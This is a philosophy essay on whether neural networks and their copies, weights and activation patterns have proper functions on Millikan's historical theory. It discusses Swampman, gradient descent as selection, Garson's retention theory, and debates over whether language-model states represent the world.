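# Do copied, distilled, merged and hand-written neural networks inherit functions?

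## How a thing can get its function from its past

In philosophy, a thing's function is what it is for. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful, but that isn't its function. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Some say a thing's function depends on what it can do now and what it contributes to a larger system. Others say it depends on the thing's history. On this view, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which is part of why hearts exist today. Theories of this kind are called historical or etiological theories, and those that appeal to a history of selection are called selected-effects theories.

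The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan set out an especially detailed theory of this sort in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she calls a function that comes from a thing's history its "proper function". According to Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, her central insight is her use of copying, which makes a thing's function depend on the earlier items it derives from and on the circumstances in which some copies survived and others did not. Matthen adds that the theory's historical character remains contested. The theory implies that two things can be alike down to the last molecule and still differ in function if their pasts differ. This consequence in particular puts people off, but Millikan openly accepts it.

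For hearts, that consequence arises only in thought experiments, since no heart has ever had an exact double. But engineers copy artificial neural networks exactly many times a day. They also compress, retrain and merge them, and occasionally write them by hand.

### Two files with the same numbers

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple steps. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. The weights and the network's layout, which specifies what is multiplied by what, together determine how the network responds to any input. Engineers usually find good weights by training. A training procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A large language model has billions of weights,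 which are stored in a weight file. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and carries out the arithmetic. The computer is then running an instance of the network, and any number of machines can run instances of the same file at once.

Suppose engineers train a small network on a million labelled messages to sort spam from ordinary mail. A random number generator then produces a second weight file with the same numbers in the same order, on a machine that had no contact with the first, for someone who had never thought about spam. This coincidence is far too improbable ever to happen, but it is logically possible. Both files classify every message identically when loaded into the same program. Does the second file also have the function of filtering spam? If it sends a letter from the bank to the spam folder, has the second network made a mistake, or has it only produced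 a number that its owner dislikes?

Several things in a network might have a function. The whole weight file might have one, such as sorting email. So might a circuit, a part of a trained network that does an identifiable job, such as a small group of weights that responds to links whose visible text does not match the address behind them. An activation pattern, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for one message and then discards, might also have a function, as might the output, such as the verdict "spam" on that message. Copying a weight file also copies its circuits, but a running instance makes new activation patterns and outputs for every message. This difference matters because Millikan's theory has separate provisions for things that people or organisms copy and things that some device produces.

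### Copies, and families of copies

Millikan starts from what she calls reproduction. Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* that, on her account, B reproduces A in some respect if B is that way because A was, and B would have differed accordingly had A differed. A photocopy reproduces the original page because the marks on the page caused the marks on the copy, and different marks would have produced a different copy. A person's left arm does not reproduce the parents' left arms, however much it looks like them, because the child would still have been born with two arms if both parents had lost their left arms in childhood.

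The test applies to each feature separately. A photocopier reproduces the writing on the front of a sheet, but usually not the thickness of the paper or whatever is on the back. Millikan calls the features that do carry over the "reproductively established" properties. This literature was not written with weight files in mind, but the test applies to them easily. When someone copies a file from one disk to another, every number in the copy depends on the number in the original. The randomly written file fails the test on every number, because the generator would have written the same numbers even if the trained file had held entirely different weights.

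A reproductively established family is a group of things related by reproduction. The simple case is a first-order family, whose members all have the same or similar character because they derive it, by repeated copying, from the same model or models. Photocopies of one page form such a family. Matching genes in two siblings also belong to the same family because both derive from the parents' gene, although neither was copied from the other.

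Arms and hearts fall outside this definition, as the test with the missing arms shows, so Millikan adds another to cover them. A higher-order family is a set of things that members of an earlier family have produced in approximately the same way, in performing or trying to perform the same proper function. Hearts qualify because certain genes make them, and one function of those genes is to make hearts that pump. The definition is recursive because it relies on the functions of genes, which genes have because they are copies of earlier genes.

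Hearts do not copy one another, so a higher-order family like that of hearts has no reproduced properties to define it. Instead, it has what Millikan calls a Normal character, meaning the properties shared by all members that were produced in the way that historically explains the producers' success. A structure can be Normal in this sense even if it is rare.

By these definitions, the copies of one weight file form a first-order family, and the corresponding circuits in those copies form another. A spam filter's verdicts, like hearts, are not copied from one another, because the filter computes each one separately. If the weights have the function of producing correct verdicts, the verdicts form a higher-order family, but if the weights have no function, the verdicts form no such family.

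### What it takes to have a direct proper function

A thing's function has to be connected with the reason the thing exists, so belonging to a family is not enough. A photocopier may reproduce a coffee stain through ten generations of copies without the stain having any function.

Larry Wright made an influential attempt at this in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. This formula gives the right answer for hearts but the wrong one for a case recounted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him keeps him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current flow, so by the formula the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright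 conceded the point and amended his analysis.

Millikan's first idea, which was close to Wright's, was that a thing's function is something that similar things once did and that helped to bring it about. Roloff shows that natural cycles are a problem for this idea. Rain in one round of the water cycle helps to cause the next round, yet rain has no function. Requiring reproduction rules out this case, because the stages of the water cycle do not copy one another, but it does not rule out the earth's orbit. If the earth had been elsewhere last year, moving at a different speed, it would be elsewhere this year, so its position and velocity pass the test for reproduction.

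Selection is what the orbit lacks. Selection *of* a thing only means that it became more common. Selection *for* an effect means that things with a certain character produced the effect more often than things without it, and that this difference explains why the character spread. Millikan built the idea into her definition of a direct proper function. Let *m* be a member of a reproductively established family *R*, and let *C* be the character that *R* has, whether by copying or as its Normal character. Then *m* has *F* as a direct proper function if and only if:

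1. Some ancestors of *m* performed *F*.
2. *C* correlated positively with *F* over a set of items that included those ancestors and also things without *C*, in part because having *C* directly caused the ancestors to perform *F*.
3. One legitimate explanation of why *m* exists refers to this correlation. Either the correlation led directly to the reproduction of *m*, or it explains why the family *R* proliferated and so why *m* is there.

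For a human heart, *C* is a certain structure of chambers and valves, and *F* is pumping blood. Earlier hearts pumped, and those with the structure pumped more reliably because of it. That is why the genes for the structure spread and why this heart exists. Thumping also passes the first two steps, since hearts with this structure thump. It fails the third because thumping is not part of any good explanation of why hearts exist. The stain on the photocopy fails for a similar reason, since nobody made further copies because of anything the stain did.

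The correlation in the definition also requires that there were things without *C* for comparison. Whether the many small adjustments of training provide such things is disputed.

Millikan (1989), *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a theoretical definition of function, much as a chemist defines water as H₂O. The definition describes the phenomenon that, she thinks, underlies the cases in which people speak of purposes. Early critics had objected that natural selection cannot be part of what "function" means, because William Harvey knew what the heart was for long before anyone had the theory. Millikan replies that this would be a good objection to an analysis of the ordinary concept, which she is not offering. Millikan (2021) calls argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and counts proper function as one useful notion among several. Her definitions can therefore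 settle whether a neural network has proper functions, but they don't rule out speaking of its functions in some other sense.

### Why a heart that cannot pump is still for pumping

Roloff follows Millikan in holding that a malformed heart has the function of pumping blood even if it has never pumped and never could. This follows from the three conditions, which concern what the ancestors did and why the family spread. They attribute the character *C* to the family and do not require that *m* itself have *C* or be able to do *F*. A malformed heart belongs to the family, and so has its function, because the genes made it while carrying out, badly, the same job that produced the healthy ones. The wording "approximately" and "trying to perform" is there to include such cases. Millikan's *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) makes the general point that, since proper functions come from history,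 a thing may be incapable of serving any of its own.

Millikan's chief argument for looking at history is that things can be defective. Names such as "can opener", "kidney" and "mating display" group things by function, and every such group can have defective members. A broken can opener is still a can opener. A theory that bases functions on present abilities has to explain why, and resemblance is not enough. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and scratches left on a rock by a glacier are not an instance of the word "green", however closely they match its letters. In some groups even the typical member fails to perform its function. Most mating displays, for example, may attract no mate.

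Millikan is mainly responding to Robert Cummins, for whom a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. She finds this a useful account of what a thing functions *as*. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, and a rock may function as a paperweight. But a thing that functions as a pump has to be able to pump, so on Cummins's account a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping.

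One might try to repair such theories by saying that a thing's function is what it would do under normal conditions, but Millikan argues that history is needed to say which conditions are normal. Being under water is normal for a shark and fatal for a mouse. If normal conditions were the average conditions mice are in, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would make space normal for the remaining mouse, and its main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. Normal conditions also can't be the best ones for mice, since those would include a world without cats. The conditions that give sensible answers are the ones in which mice have historically found themselves, or in which their behaviour actually helped them survive, and both depend on history. Some defenders of present abilities rely on statistics instead, but Millikan's example of mating displays counts against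 that too.

Both files *function as* spam filters, in the sense that a user could rely on either. But saying that a network got the letter from the bank wrong, rather than that it did something unwelcome, requires a standard that applies whether or not the network meets it. On Millikan's view, only the right kind of history supplies such a standard.

### Functions that no ancestor had

On the account so far, a thing's function must be something its ancestors did. But many things with an obvious purpose are new, such as a sentence nobody has spoken before or a network's output in reply to a message unlike any earlier one. Millikan's rough two-part definition of 1989 allows for this. A thing can have a proper function because it is a copy of things that performed that function, and exists because they did. It can also have a proper function because it was produced by an earlier device that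 had that function and normally performs it by producing such things. Functions of this second kind are called derived proper functions.

The details depend on a chain of notions that Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* lays out using Millikan's original wording. The first is a **relational** proper function, which is the job of producing a relation. In the textbook account, the pigment-moving apparatus in a chameleon's skin has the job of giving the skin whatever colour matches the background, rather than a specific colour such as green or brown. Biologists think the colours may also serve as social signals.

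When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the apparatus temporarily has the more specific job of making the skin green. Millikan calls this an **adapted** proper function and calls the leaf its adaptor. An adapted function can be new. Even if no chameleon had ever sat on a background of exactly this shade, producing the shade would still be the function of the apparatus, because that function is determined by its general job of matching the skin to the background, together with the present background.

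A **derived** proper function belongs to what the apparatus produces. Millikan's standard example is the honeybee's waggle dance. A mechanism in the bee has the job of producing a dance whose form corresponds to where the bee found nectar, so that other bees fly there and bring nectar back. When the mechanism produces a dance that points southeast, that dance has the derived functions of making bees fly southeast and bringing in nectar.

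A product acquires only those functions that its producer performs by first making the product. Waterfowl feathers keep the bird warm and help it float, but neither is a means to the other, so a product made to serve one function would not acquire the other. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* uses "derived" more loosely, for the function that the skin mechanism of one chameleon, Sam, has at a given place and time, which is to match the background there. In the stricter vocabulary, that is an adapted function of Sam's skin mechanism, and the resulting colour pattern has the derived function.

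Roloff argues that derived functions extend a long way. If human beings have a mechanism whose job is to form concepts of whatever they have just come across, then someone who hears about democracy for the first time acquires a concept with the job of collecting and storing information about democracies, although democracy played no part in human evolution. Activation patterns seem to be natural candidates for derived functions too. Suppose that the circuit for mismatched links has the job of marking such links so that later parts of the network can flag the message. Then the pattern it produces for tonight's message would have the derived function of getting that message flagged, even if no message like it had ever come in. This conclusion follows from the definition only if the circuit does have that job.

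Roloff states that the first occurrence of a trait has no function of this historical sort unless a mechanism that already had functions produced it, and that the products of a functionless device get no derived functions either. According to Millikan, borderline cases arise when the producing mechanism has partly failed at its own task, because it can then be vague whether its product has the function.

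The same definitions apply to tools and machines. Screwdrivers, the standard example, have turning screws as a direct proper function because people kept copying earlier screwdrivers for their ability to turn screws. A can opener based on a wholly new principle has no such ancestors, but Millikan holds that it can still be a can opener, even if it does not work. She cites Christopher Robin, who called his train brake a very good brake although it had not worked yet. On her theory, a maker's intentions have their own proper functions, which match what the maker intends, so the natural reading is that a new device derives its function from the intention behind it. A company that builds and deploys a network to filter spam could give it a function in this way, whether or not training also gives it one. A function that a system has because people design, deploy or use it for a purpose may be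 called a deployment function. The owner of the randomly written file had no such purpose for it.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced a widely discussed example of a duplicate in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on philosophy, and no one can tell the difference.

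Davidson holds that he and his replica, Swampman, differ. Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, since it has never met them. It makes the sound "house", but it did not learn the sound in any setting that would give it a meaning. Davidson does not see how Swampman can mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. He claimed no originality for the story, and Stephen Stich had used a very similar one. Retellings tend to drop Davidson's qualification that an object created by accident or artifice could think. Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history with the things around it.

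Millikan had imagined an accidental double of her reader three years earlier, but with a different worry. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), she separates two defects in Swampman's past. Davidson was concerned that Swampman had no personal history of learning and dealing with houses and friends, whereas she was concerned above all that he had no evolutionary history. Swampman can start to acquire a personal history by getting to know his neighbours, which might take a week, but he can never acquire an evolutionary one.

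On Millikan's theory, Swampman's apparent heart does not have circulating blood as a proper function, because it is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it. The same goes for his eyes, and for his scratching when he itches. Since none of his parts has a function, none can be defective, and Millikan concludes that he falls under no norms at all. He is neither tall nor short, because those words compare a creature with its biological group, and he belongs to none. Apart from what an observer wants, making good soup for cannibals would be as much the function of his brain as thinking. Nothing determines what would count as using that brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and she infers that he "thinks not at all".

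That inference is the most disputable step. Someone could grant that Swampman's brain has no proper function and still call what goes on in it thinking, because it is like thinking in every way that anyone cares about. Millikan opens her paper with the worry that the dispute may be merely verbal. She answers by appealing to what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that one can learn about some by examining others. Davidson and Swampman form such a group because their insides are identical. Studying Swampman could reveal that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which studying other people never would. But humans form a real kind through descent and copying, and Swampman has no part in that. He probably has a salivation reflex, and so do most humans, but the only causal link between these facts runs through Davidson. She argues that the science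 of human psychology therefore does not cover Swampman. Philosophers have responded in many ways, some by giving up the historical theory and some by accepting what it implies about Swampman.

The case matters for minds because, according to the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), what a thought is about depends at least partly on functions. Defenders of these theories usually take functions to be historical, which would mean that two physical replicas could think about different things. A few philosophers, including Fred Dretske, have held that conscious experience also depends on such functions.

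By Millikan's definitions, the randomly written weight file is in Swampman's position because it reproduces no earlier file. The generator that wrote it has a function, but that function is to supply random numbers, and it does not give the file a function concerning spam. Testing this file would reveal everything about how the trained file behaves, just as examining Swampman would reveal Davidson's accent, but what it does with the letter from the bank would still not be a mistake. The trained file does have a past, in which training changed one set of numbers step by step into another. But nobody bred a population of spam filters and kept the best, so it is less obvious than it looks that this is the kind of past that gives a thing a function.

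## Whether training gives a network functions

A copy can inherit a function only if the original has one. Apart from any function its owner's purposes give it, the trained spam filter may get one from training, as hearts got theirs from natural selection. Several philosophers think it does. They rely on an analogy between training and natural selection that holds only in some respects.

### One weight, changed step by step

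Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight alone increased slightly. The full list of slopes is called the gradient. Each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the error, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. A method called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network, so a step on a billion weights takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps.

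The smallest network that shows what happens has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. Let every example have 1 as its input and 2 as the wanted output, and let the error be the square of the difference, (w − 2)². The slope is then 2(w − 2). With a learning rate of 0.05, one step of training gives

w′ = w − 0.05 × 2(w − 2) = 0.9w + 0.2

The weight starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.65, 0.785, 0.9065 and so on towards 2. At 2 the slope is zero, so the weight stays there.

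A weight that starts at s reaches 2 + (s − 2) × 0.9ⁿ after n steps, so raising the starting value by 1 raises the weight after n steps by 0.9ⁿ. After 44 steps, that difference is 0.0097, so less than 1% of the starting value's influence remains. The weight that started at 0.5 has by then reached 1.985.

By Millikan's test, the trained weight does not reproduce its starting value, since it neither resembles that value nor depends on it appreciably. Over a single step, however, nine-tenths of any change in the old weight carries over to the new one, so neighbouring versions are close to being copies. The process is like a chain of scribes who each correct a tenth of the remaining differences from a master text, so that the last manuscript matches the master whatever the first one contained.

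In a network with one weight, the original that training might copy is the set of examples. If the wanted output for an input of 1 had been 3, the weight would have gone to 3. Taken literally, Millikan's test therefore makes the trained weight a reproduction of the ratio between outputs and inputs in the examples. This result does not carry over to large networks, where no single weight resembles anything in the data. The starting values also have a more lasting effect there, because many different settings of the weights do a job about equally well and the start influences which of them training reaches. But a different start produces differences throughout the trained file, and these do not correspond to the changes at the start as they would in a copy.

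### Ancestors without rivals

Of Millikan's three conditions for a direct proper function, the one about ancestors is the easiest to meet. In a training run, the only candidates for ancestors are the network's own earlier versions. For example, if a spam filter trained for 100,000 steps has a circuit that detects mismatched links, that circuit was probably already getting messages with such links flagged a thousand steps before the end. The final circuit is the way it is largely because the earlier one was that way, so it has an ancestor that did the same job.

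The second condition also requires a comparison with networks that lack the circuit, which are harder to find. Versions from the start of the run lacked it and flagged fewer of these messages, but they don't provide the needed comparison because they developed into the later versions rather than competing with them. Similarly, adults lift heavier loads than children do, but nobody would say that adult muscles won out over children's, since every adult was once a child.

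The requirement that the comparison explain why the thing exists also raises a problem. Gradient descent responds to what a change would do. In the small example, a weight of 0 contributes nothing to the output, since it turns every input into 0. One step still moves it to 0.2, because the slope of the error at 0 means that a larger weight would lower the error. No ancestor has performed anything at that point, so past performance cannot explain the step.

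The explanation improves once the weight has reached 2. The weight stays there because the network then gives the wanted output, and if someone changed the examples so that it no longer did, the next training steps would move the weight. Similarly, later steps would have changed the spam filter's circuit if it had started to raise the error, so the circuit is still there partly because it worked. Training therefore both builds structures and leaves working ones in place, and the case for selection rests mainly on the second.

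A different procedure would clearly satisfy Millikan's definition. It starts with a weight of 0.5, makes ten copies with small random changes, runs them all, deletes every copy except the one with the smallest error, and repeats. The weight ends up near 2 this way too, but here it has real ancestors that competed with real rivals and were copied because of what they did. Engineers sometimes train networks by such evolutionary methods. More often they train a handful of networks with different settings and keep the best, which is selection among whole networks, though usually for a single round.

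Applied strictly, then, the definition gives a bred weight of 2 a direct proper function but may give none to a weight of 2 produced by gradient descent. Some will take this as a reason to relax the definition. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. Weight settings that reduce the error are more likely to stay, and on their view a setting's function is determined by its role in reducing the error. The one difference they call crucial is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower error. They think this doesn't matter for theories like Millikan's, because both processes create "a clear sense of a goal" and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

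Selection does not seem to require random variation. Millikan's conditions do not restrict where new variants come from, and a plant breeder who could order useful mutations from a catalogue would still be selecting if she grew the plants and kept the best. But training also lacks rival variants, and an appeal to goals does not make up for that. Suppose a bottle of water at 0.5 degrees is put in a refrigerator at 2 degrees, and every minute it closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Its temperature follows the same rule as the weight, w′ = 0.9w + 0.2. The temperature approaches a definite end point, and one can measure how far it still has to go, but reaching 2 degrees is not the bottle's purpose. If the weight has a function and the temperature has none, the reason must lie outside the rule they share. One obvious difference is that somebody set up the training procedure to produce networks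 that work, and people have copied such procedures many times.

### What a language model's states are for

Philosophers who think that training selects also disagree about what it selects for. The question is most pressing for language models, many of which are trained only on text. Teleosemantic theories explain what a state is about by its function, so on these theories the answer determines whether anything inside such a model is about things such as dogs and elections or only about words.

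Training a language model usually takes two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, engineers adjust the weights further, often using people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish the network's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. For an inner state to be about something in the world, the published version (2026) requires that the state stand in suitable causal and informational relations to that thing, and that a history of selection have given the state the function of carrying the information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal condition is easy to meet, because text comes from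 people who deal with the world. Most people likewise know of enriched uranium only through what others have said and written.

For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely chiefly on fine-tuning. Their example is Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of the answers that judges prefer and lowers the probability of the ones they reject. If the judges rank pairs of answers solely by how much truth each contains, training reinforces inner states because those states help the model give accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how things are and not just on patterns in language, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states acquire the function of tracking the world and keep it even when the model gets something wrong.

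They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes have the same effect. The same state of affairs can be described in countless ways. A network that tracks the state of affairs and derives the wording from it needs far fewer weights than one that memorises the wordings, so training a network with limited weights to predict well favours tracking.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. It came to predict mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that guess from the network's activations alone whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A good probe might still pick up information that the network itself never uses.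 To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predictions changed to fit it. They also removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on those games.

These experiments give good reason to think that the network predicts moves using something that corresponds to the board. It is less clear whether this something has the function of tracking the *board* or the transcript. Each position follows from the earlier moves, so anything that tracks one also tracks the other. If a player wrote down the wrong square, the pieces on the table would differ from those in the transcript, and the network's states would match the transcript. Training would reinforce this, because the network has to predict the next moves in the text. Goldstein and Levinstein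 remark that the rules of Othello are a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not, but they hold that a network may come to represent the world as a means of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the claim about pre-training to limited domains, since games have fixed rules and ordinary writing does not.

Fine-tuning has the same problem, with judges in place of transcripts. Suppose all the judges believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Fine-tuning then rewards a model that repeats this and penalises one that denies it. Training rewards tracking the facts and tracking the judges' beliefs equally when the judges are right, but rewards only the latter when they are wrong. Evolution differs because a toad that snaps at a drifting scrap of leaf goes hungry whatever it took the leaf for, whereas a language model is rewarded as much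 for a falsehood the judges accept as for a truth.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, questions whether language models have the required selection history at all. It concludes that activation patterns in pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these patterns towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in ratings of answers. The paper also denies that understanding, at least, requires states directed at the world. If so, a model might be competent about the world even though its states were about something else.

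Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects more broadly. He argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility on animals without language that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force for systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. Such a system, he says, borrows its connection with the world from human raters. The Great Wall example shows why his point about the raters is a good one. But a borrowed connection is not a defect on Millikan's theory. The bee's dance owes all its functions to the mechanism that produces it, and people learn most of what they know about uranium from others. What matters is whether the raters pass on a connection with uranium or only one with their opinions of it.

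The objection is also weaker where success does not depend on anyone's opinion. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on images, language and records of movement. They think that training keeps some states in these models because those states help choose actions that change the world as intended. They also suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly "alien", since networks and animals are under such different pressures. Othello-GPT is a mild example. Nanda and colleagues later found that it marks squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, whereas earlier probes had looked for black and white.

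Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a resemblance between a model's inner states and things in the world, like that between a map and a city, gives those states content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains success at a task. What counts as the task depends on the training. According to Williams, pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce statistically probable continuations, while fine-tuning with human feedback selects against semantically inappropriate outputs because they are inappropriate. He regards it as a live empirical possibility that models trained on text represent things in the world. This seems a fair assessment, since a maplike structure could help with either task.

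Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should decide whether a model's words mean anything, when pre-training is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who quote him, reply that he confuses how impressive a system is with whether its inner states have meaning, since some simple organisms have meaningful inner states and some impressive systems may have none. Their reply succeeds on any historical theory of function, because on such theories what a thing is for is separate from how well it performs.

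Grindrod's word "marginal" raises a different worry, though. Fine-tuning methods commonly penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour, so most of a fine-tuned model's inner states were there beforehand, and often fine-tuning only left them in place. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument therefore depends on a theory on which a state can get a function by being left in place.

### Selection among things that do not reproduce

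The American philosopher Justin Garson set out such a theory, which he calls the generalized selected effects theory, in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019). His definition, which Roloff quotes, makes a trait's function an activity that led to the trait's differential reproduction "or its differential retention, in a population". Differential reproduction covers hearts, and differential retention covers things that never reproduce but outlast others because of what they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own condition is similar, since a state can qualify if carrying information helped the system persist or reproduce.

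Garson's main example is an octopus that meets a crab. One of the octopus's neurons fires when it sees a crab and connects to two others, one that triggers an attack and one that triggers a retreat. The two connections, or synapses, are equally strong at first, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to flee. It attacks, and the crab hurts it. Pain receptors then set off a mechanism that weakens the synapse leading to attack, and after that the octopus will probably retreat from crabs. According to Garson, the function of the surviving synapse is to cause retreat from crabs, because that effect made it outlast the other. The process took one encounter and involved no reproduction.

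Garson argues that the reasons people accept selected-effects theories also support the extension. These theories explain why a trait is there, distinguish its function from its accidental effects, and allow it to malfunction. The surviving synapse is there because it causes retreat, any other effects it has are accidents, and it could later fail to cause retreat. Garson concludes that requiring reproduction is arbitrary if the theory can do all of this without it.

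Neural networks offer close parallels. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a clock face, where the sum starts again from zero after a fixed number. At first the network memorised its examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples it did well on new sums too, because it had developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. The two methods existed together in the network for a while, and then the memorised answers disappeared from the weights. On Garson's theory, the circuit for the general method would seem to have the function of giving correct sums, provided that the two methods belonged to a population.

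Roloff objects to that proviso. Some rocks on a beach are harder than others, and after a century of waves the hard ones remain. Nobody wants to say that the function of their hardness is to resist the sea, and Garson excludes them by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival. But Karen Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do affect one another, because the waves knock them together and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson answers that a true population must have a high degree of linkage, meaning that many of the possible interactions between its members occur. In a pile of ten rocks, each one touches only a few others. Roloff replies that in a pile of three, every rock may grind against every other, which is the highest possible linkage. The same is true of rocks shaken in a machine until the soft ones are dust, an example he takes from Brandon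 Conley.

Peter Schulte tried to rescue the theory by requiring competition, in which one thing lowers another's chances by doing what improves its own. Roloff thinks competition may be necessary but is not sufficient, since predators and their prey also compete in this sense without forming one population. In the octopus, the two synapses compete with many things besides each other, including other structures in the same brain. Their survival depends on that of the octopus, so they also compete indirectly with rival octopuses and their neurons. The synapse survived because the one beside it led to pain, but that explanation is lost if all of these competitors belong to the population. No rule about interactions that Roloff considers picks out just the two synapses.

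The outer boundary of a population is clearer for networks than for octopuses, because the weights of a network affect one another's slopes at every training step, while networks trained separately don't affect each other at all. Boundaries within a network are harder to draw. Almost every weight affects the slope of almost every other, so the whole network is a single population with very high linkage, whereas the competition that matters in the clock example was between two methods. Training can also resemble the rock shaker. Engineers often add a small penalty for large weights, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the weight is useful enough to offset the penalty, so weights that do nothing shrink toward zero. A theory that counts this as selection for a function needs a principled reason not to count what happens to the rocks as well.

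Roloff also objects that retention explains only why one individual still exists, whereas selection through reproduction explains why a trait spread, and so why an individual has that trait and not some other. And because retention keeps nearly all of an individual's properties at once, it cannot single out one trait. He allows that functions from retention may have some explanatory use, but he regards them as marginal cases at best. Anyone who thinks that a language model's states got their functions by surviving fine-tuning has to accept that those functions are marginal at best or answer Roloff's objections.

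### What the learning algorithm hands down

Roloff's own treatment of the octopus needs neither a population nor repeated rounds of selection. Brains probably contain a mechanism that strengthens connections when the behaviour they caused succeeds. The mechanism evolved in the ordinary way, so it has an ordinary proper function, which is relational because it concerns whatever behaviour happens to succeed. If attacking crabs has succeeded, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of strengthening the connections that led to those attacks. The strengthened connections then have the function of causing attacks on crabs, a derived proper function that they get from the mechanism's evolved one.

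Roloff does not take the step from brains to machines, but Millikan's definitions seem to allow it. People have copied gradient descent and backpropagation from textbook to textbook and from one program library to the next for decades. Each copy carries out the steps it does because of an earlier one, so the copies form a first-order family. Earlier copies produced working networks because of those steps. Unlike the networks they train, these algorithms had real rivals. Other learning procedures produced good networks less often or less efficiently, which helps explain why engineers kept copying these and dropped many of the others. All three conditions therefore hold.

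The proper function of gradient descent would then be relational, since nobody copied it for sorting spam in particular. Its function is to produce a network that does whatever the examples and the error measure determine, much as the function of a chameleon's skin is to match whatever is behind it. Given a million labelled messages, the algorithm has the adapted function of producing a network that sorts spam, and the network has the derived function of sorting spam.

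This function extends to the network's parts, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error, as the octopus's brain strengthens a connection because of what it led to. The circuit for mismatched links would therefore have the function of getting messages with such links flagged, and its activation patterns could then have derived functions. The trained filter would then be making a mistake when it sends the bank's letter to the spam folder.

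This route avoids several earlier difficulties. The function never depended on the starting value, so it does not matter that training has erased that value's influence. A weight can move from 0 to 0.2 before it has contributed anything, because the algorithm's past successes explain the step. A badly trained network still has its function, as a malformed heart does, provided that the algorithm produced it while performing its own function. Structures that never affected the error, such as leftovers from the random start, have no derived function because the algorithm did not put them there.

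Training could also explain how activation patterns get functions during in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, colour words paired with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, examples of reds were enough for the model to place blues correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model selects activation patterns that suit the task during such a run. This is selection in a thin sense, because the patterns have no ancestors and vanish when the run ends. But if training gave the model the function of adapting to whatever examples come in, the patterns can have derived functions without being selected themselves.

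Some supporters of the derived route may not like its consequences. Engineers kept gradient descent because the networks it produced did well on new cases, since a network that is right only about its training examples has little use. If so, the algorithm's function is to produce networks that generalise. The clock network in its early phase, when it was right about all its training examples but did poorly on other cases, would then count as a failure. It would count as a success on Goldstein and Levinstein's account, which ties a setting's function to its role in reducing the error during training. The two accounts also differ on circuits that exploit a quirk of the training examples. A spam filter might learn to flag every message sent on a Tuesday because its training examples included a lot of Tuesday spam. On Goldstein and Levinstein's account, the circuit's function would be to flag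 Tuesday's mail. On the derived route, its function is at most to catch spam, which it does badly.

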